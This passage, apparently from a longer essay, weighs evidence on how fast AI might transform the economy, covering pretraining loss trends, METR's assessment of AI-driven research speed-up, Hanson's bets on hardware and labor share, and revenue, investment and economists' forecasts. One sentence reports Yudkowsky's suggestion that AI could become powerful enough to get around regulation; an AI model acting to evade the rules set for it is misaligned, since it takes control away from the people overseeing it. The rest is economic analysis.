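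Data from OpenAI bear more directly on whether AI research has sped up than time horizons do, since time horizons only measure what models can do. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR post by Cotra and Denain (2026) with Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

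It is far from clear that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The earlier figures fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He adds that the sample of code is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

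Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs. Two broader indexes of AI ability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the speedup.

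The evidence from Anthropic is more direct, but the public can't see most of it. METR researchers spent months studying the company's data to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says METR estimated that ability in general was improving about twice as fast, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible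 readings.

If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software. If computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to

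√(labor × compute),

so with compute fixed, labor has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, and Cotra therefore guesses that the current figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. A more cautious estimate came from METR's Thomas Kwa in July. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa concluded only that coding agents made each researcher more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*.

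Anthropic's speed-up may also have another explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that doubling to AI doing research. Anthropic's models show one similar doubling about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from the same method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on.

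Even if AI did cause the speed-up, progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces better AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if each trip around the loop brings a larger gain than the last. Davidson thinks the METR findings are strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, and more moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra labor from the start, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

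Hanson could accept most of this and still reject foom. OpenAI sped up first, then Anthropic caught up and moved ahead. That looks like competition between suppliers, and if they all get similar help from AI, the result is a global takeoff. He could add that AI companies short of computing power have to buy chips and electricity from everyone else, so a research boom would soon make these companies spend more.

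Hanson's late dates for a takeoff are harder to defend, because in his own work on growth modes, a new mode can exist on a small scale long before it dominates, and can be recognized by its growth rate. By that standard, AI research is one of the first places to look for a new mode. The available evidence points to a speed-up there, though its size and cause are uncertain.

### How much warning the economy would give

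Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, takes a middle position in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expects the economy to change before the most powerful AI arrives, because slightly weaker but already very valuable systems will come first. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling starts. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

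Growth of 19% would be obvious, but it could begin only a few years after growth that looked normal. In another invented case, AI makes up 1% of world output and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is 4% in the first year, 6.6% in the third, 15% in the fifth and 24% in the sixth. AI's share rises from 1% to 7% after three years and 22% after five. This supports Hanson's choice of indicator, since the share rises sooner and more clearly than total growth. But that is a few years' warning, and he expects the next transition alone to take about a decade.

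In a discussion with Kokotajlo about how long AI would take to affect output, Christiano argued that AI products will take far less time to develop than past products did, so firms can profit from each version before a much better one appears. Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded. Yudkowsky has suggested that regulation could keep AI from changing the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. When he and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky complained that people who believe in a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. People often forecast both gradual progress and distant AI, but Christiano's test requires only gradual progress.

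In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that its economic effects will take decades, however quickly its abilities improve, because people and organizations can only change so fast. Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Evidence from programming partly supports them. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*.

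If these critics are correct, Hanson is right to expect a gradual economic transition, but AI's small share becomes weaker evidence about AI's capabilities. A hospital or a ministry may need years to reorganize its work around a system that could already do much of it, and AI would earn little there in the meantime. AI companies can reorganize much faster, so slow adoption elsewhere would hold down AI's share without necessarily slowing AI research.

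## What hardware, jobs and revenue data have shown

In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), Hanson offered 20-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5% of the US economy by 2025. Its share had fallen from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012. Many people were predicting that computers would soon take over far more jobs, and Elon Musk had just warned of something seriously dangerous within ten years at most. Hanson reasoned that if software was about to do many more jobs, demand for software would soar, and so would demand for the computers it runs on. One person accepted the bet on Twitter, for $50, and another offered to take Hanson's side at 30-1.

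Hanson also bet Chris Hallquist $1,200 to $100 that the labor share, the part of income paid to workers, would not fall below 40% by 2025. The labor share had dropped from 64% to 58% in a decade, but he doubted that automation was the main cause. He would break even at 20-1 odds if his chance of losing were 1 in 21, or about 5%, and at the 12-1 odds of the Hallquist bet if it were about 8%.

### Who won the bets

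Hanson won both. *Gross Domestic Product* (2025), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), puts the hardware industry's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other industries, at $299.8 billion in 2024. That is about 1.0% of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. For 2025, Thomas's *U.S. Production*, a government report on manufacturing, uses BEA data to give $297.3 billion in 2017 prices, about 1.2% of GDP in the same prices. The industry's share never came close to the threshold. All durable goods manufacturing, which includes cars, aircraft and machinery as well as computers, made up only about 5% of GDP in 2025, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026).

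The labor share was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest since the series began in 1947, but still almost 14 points above the threshold. Hanson had already declared victory on January 1, 2025, adding that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found".

These thresholds were a fair test of the claim that computers would take most jobs by 2025, which was wrong. But they were much too far from existing levels to detect a takeoff that might begin a few years later. If the hardware share had started doubling every two years in 2024, it would not have passed 5% until 2029. Hanson's win should also barely change the estimate of someone who gave a 20% chance to a takeoff by 2035, and who thought he had a 98% chance of winning if one was coming and a 99.9% chance if not. That person should still put the probability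 of a takeoff at 19.7%.

The hardware series is also a poor measure of how much hardware people were buying, which is what Hanson wanted to know. It counts the value added by producers in the United States, so it leaves out most of the value of a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Texas. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), five American technology companies spent $381 billion on data centers and other capital goods in 2025. That is more than the value added of the American computer and electronics industry, whose share of GDP had fallen since the bet. Hanson would still have won the bet if it had counted purchases, since $381 billion is about 1.2% of US GDP, but he would have seen that spending was booming.

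### Jobs, pay and productivity

Hanson also looked for an automation revolution in data on individual jobs. In *Testing the automation revolution hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Hanson used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict a job's level of automation from its pay and employment, two published measures of its vulnerability to automation, and 251 job features in O*NET, a government database of occupations.

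Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures explained about 15% of the variation in automation. The 25 best job features explained about 55%, and the other predictors added little to them. These features made sense in terms of traditional kinds of automation, and the same ones worked throughout the twenty years. The jobs themselves had changed, becoming more suitable for automation. Increases in a job's automation predicted no change in its pay or in how many people did it. Scholl and Hanson found no sign of a revolution in automation and suggested that workers had little to fear if one came.

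That last suggestion goes beyond the data. The reports end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so they describe workplaces without language models. Twenty years of gradual automation may have left pay and employment unaffected because machines took over a few tasks at a time and people did the rest. A system that could do nearly all the tasks in a job might have a very different effect. Repeating the study's analysis with newer data would be a good way to check whether language models are a new kind of automation. If they are, the features that best predict automation should have changed since 2022.

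The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

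AI probably can't explain the whole decline, which started only five months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms had reorganized any work around it. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, adds in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* that young graduates had an unusually good job market in the early 2020s, and that when their unemployment rose in 2024, so did everyone else's. It describes the direct estimates of AI's effect on hiring as "all over the place".

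The labor share has kept falling too. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. An index in BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a further drop of 0.7% in the third quarter, which would put the share at about 52.5%. If it kept falling at the pace of the first three quarters of 2026, it would reach Hallquist's 40% in about nine years.

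Most of the decline in labor's share of income since 2000 came before AI could have had much effect on it. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalization, among other things, and the latest drop to output growing faster than wages. EPI points out that profits were a smaller share of income in nonfinancial corporations at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023, although firms were adopting AI during those two years. The labor share is therefore a poor indicator of AI's progress.

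EPI suggests looking at productivity, or output per hour of work, which has to rise if firms make as much as before with fewer workers. According to BLS, productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, the same as its average rate since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. If AI is replacing workers on a large scale, these figures don't yet show it.

GDP growth also looks ordinary. US output grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25. That is fast, but quarterly rates vary a lot. The rate fell from 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.5% in the fourth.

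Some of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth, or 0.4 percentage points, in the year to the end of 2025. EPI gets a similar figure for the first half of 2025 by comparing AI-related investment's contribution to growth with its average contribution from 2007 to 2019. It warns that the true effect is smaller because much of the equipment is imported. Data centers grew by about 40% in a year but were only 0.1% of GDP, so they added 0.04 percentage points to growth.

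### Revenue and investment

Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached $100 million in 2023 and $30 billion in the spring of 2026. By early May, it was reportedly close to $45 billion, equal to about 0.04% of the world's annual output of about $111 trillion.

There is no official figure for the total revenue of AI companies. A reasonable round estimate for the end of 2026 is 0.3% of world output, or about $330 billion a year, which allows for OpenAI, Google and the rest, and for growth since May. This could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even doubled it is far below the 5% that Hanson gave as an upper limit in 2022, which would be about $5.5 trillion.

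A broader estimate for the United States alone is also below 5%. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a paper by Anton Korinek and other economists, puts the country's "AI GDP" at roughly $250 billion in 2025, or about 0.8% of US GDP, according to a summary in the newsletter Import AI. The paper also puts US spending on AI computing at $219 billion that year, so the AI GDP estimate probably reflects investment more than sales to customers.

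Hanson was right, then, that AI's economic share is small. But he also said it was "rising very slowly", and this is no longer true. Anthropic's revenue grew 300-fold in three years. Investment has grown less wildly but from a much higher base. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| Year | Capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
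| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These are worldwide totals and include some spending on warehouses and offices, so the percentages are approximate. The 2026 figure is about 0.7% of world output. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s.

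Wachter and Wachter use the spending to work out what the companies must be expecting. In their model, the AI sector's output is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α,

where K is its capital, z is its productivity and α is the share of income that goes to capital. A firm keeps investing until one more dollar of capital earns just enough to cover its cost, which is the required return r plus depreciation δ. Leaving aside the chance of further booms, this gives

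K = z (α/(r + δ))^(1/(1−α)).

The amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to productivity, so a large jump in investment implies that the firm expects a large jump in productivity. AI productivity has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending planned through 2027. That alone would add 5 percentage points to total US growth by 2030 and bring AI's share of the economy to 8%. Further jumps of the same size could raise the gain to as much as 58 points and the share to 39%.

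This method is limited because investment reflects only what companies believe. Telecommunications companies also invested as if demand would soar, and many went bankrupt. High investment therefore doesn't disprove Hanson's 2016 prediction that the AI boom would bust like earlier ones. But it does show that people with a great deal of money at stake disagree with him about how soon AI's income will grow.

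### How quickly a small share can become a large one

If AI's share is s now and doubles every D years, the time it takes to reach a larger share S is

D log₂(S/s).

Going from 0.3% to 50% takes about 7.4 doublings.

| Share doubles every | Years from 0.3% to 5% | Years from 0.3% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 7 |
| 2 years | 8 | 15 |
| 5 years | 20 | 37 |
| 20 years | 81 | 148 |

A true starting share of 0.15% or 0.6% would add or remove only one doubling, so the growth rate matters much more. Hanson's median date for human-level AI is 2150, about 124 years away. If human-level AI arrives when the share reaches 50%, that date would fit a share that doubles roughly every 17 years. AI revenue has recently been doubling in well under a year.

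AI revenue can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. If Anthropic's revenue grew another 300-fold in three years, it would reach $9 trillion, and three years after that it would be about 24 times current world output. Growth usually slows much sooner. In the investor ICONIQ's data on fast-growing software companies, growth rates drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue is now tripling every year (a growth rate of 200%) and that rate drops by 40% with each doubling, then after seven doublings it would be under 6% a year. That is hardly faster than the whole economy grows in current dollars, so AI's share would level off well before it reached half.

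AI's growth also faces physical limits. Unless models become more efficient, each doubling of AI's work needs more chips, data centers and power plants, which take years to build. The customers who are easiest to win, such as programmers, also adopt AI first.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet shown the usual slowdown in growth. Both kept growing by more than 100% a year after their revenue had reached several billion dollars, and Anthropic's growth sped up in early 2026. This makes it harder to predict when their growth will slow, but no less likely that it eventually will. Five years and twenty years are both reasonable estimates of how long AI's share of the economy will take to reach 5%, but eighty years is not, unless growth slows very sharply and soon.

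### Why revenue understates use

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and the price of AI has been falling quickly. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

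If revenue triples in a year while the price of a given ability falls 13-fold, customers are buying 39 times as much of that ability. Even if revenue stays flat, they are buying 13 times as much. The paper that Import AI summarizes makes a similar adjustment and finds that US AI output grew about 24-fold in 2025. It warns that finance ministries relying on conventional statistics may not be ready if AI starts to replace workers and wage tax revenue falls.

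But these multiples exaggerate the gain in value. As answers get cheaper, people use them for less important purposes, so 39 times as many answers aren't worth 39 times as much. Many customers also switch to the newest and most expensive model instead of buying more of an old one. A reader of Import AI also objected that GDP is supposed to measure the dollar value of what people buy, and that a technology's promise doesn't count until somebody uses it to produce something.

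Falling prices are a problem for Hanson's indicator, as his own hardware series shows. Computers became far more powerful between 1997 and 2024, yet the industry's share of the US economy fell by more than half, partly because production moved abroad and partly because computing became cheap. Falling prices could also keep AI's share of spending modest.

Hanson has a partial answer. If AI gets cheap because suppliers compete, the money should go to whatever is still scarce, such as chips and electricity, which is why he bet on hardware. By that reasoning, investment in computing, which roughly doubled in 2026, is a better warning sign than AI companies' revenue.

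### What economists expect

Most economists don't expect growth to change much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical economist forecast US growth of about 2.5% a year through 2050, although the economists on average gave a 61% chance to at least moderate AI progress by 2030. That level of progress would include AI that completes five-day programming tasks and runs research laboratories with some human help.

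The economists surveyed also gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress. In this scenario, AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030 and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do almost all industrial work. Even then, the median forecast was growth of only 3.5% a year. The share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop.

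The economists mostly gave reasons for delay. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expected slow adoption, and they added that power plants and data centers take years to build and that an aging population holds growth back. These are good reasons to expect a lag of several years, but it is harder to see why they would still apply in 2050, twenty years after machines had become able to do nearly all industrial work, including building power plants. The economists were also unsure, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

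Productivity forecasts also vary widely. EPI cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.15 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade, and Goldman Sachs, which expects about 1.5 points, or closer to 1 after subtracting what AI takes from other technologies. EPI notes that even 1.5 points would be no larger than the acceleration of the late 1990s.

The US economy would double in about 28 years at 2.5% growth, 20 years at 3.5%, and ten years at 7%, the top of the economists' range. All of these are far slower than the doubling every few months that Hanson expects of a new growth mode.
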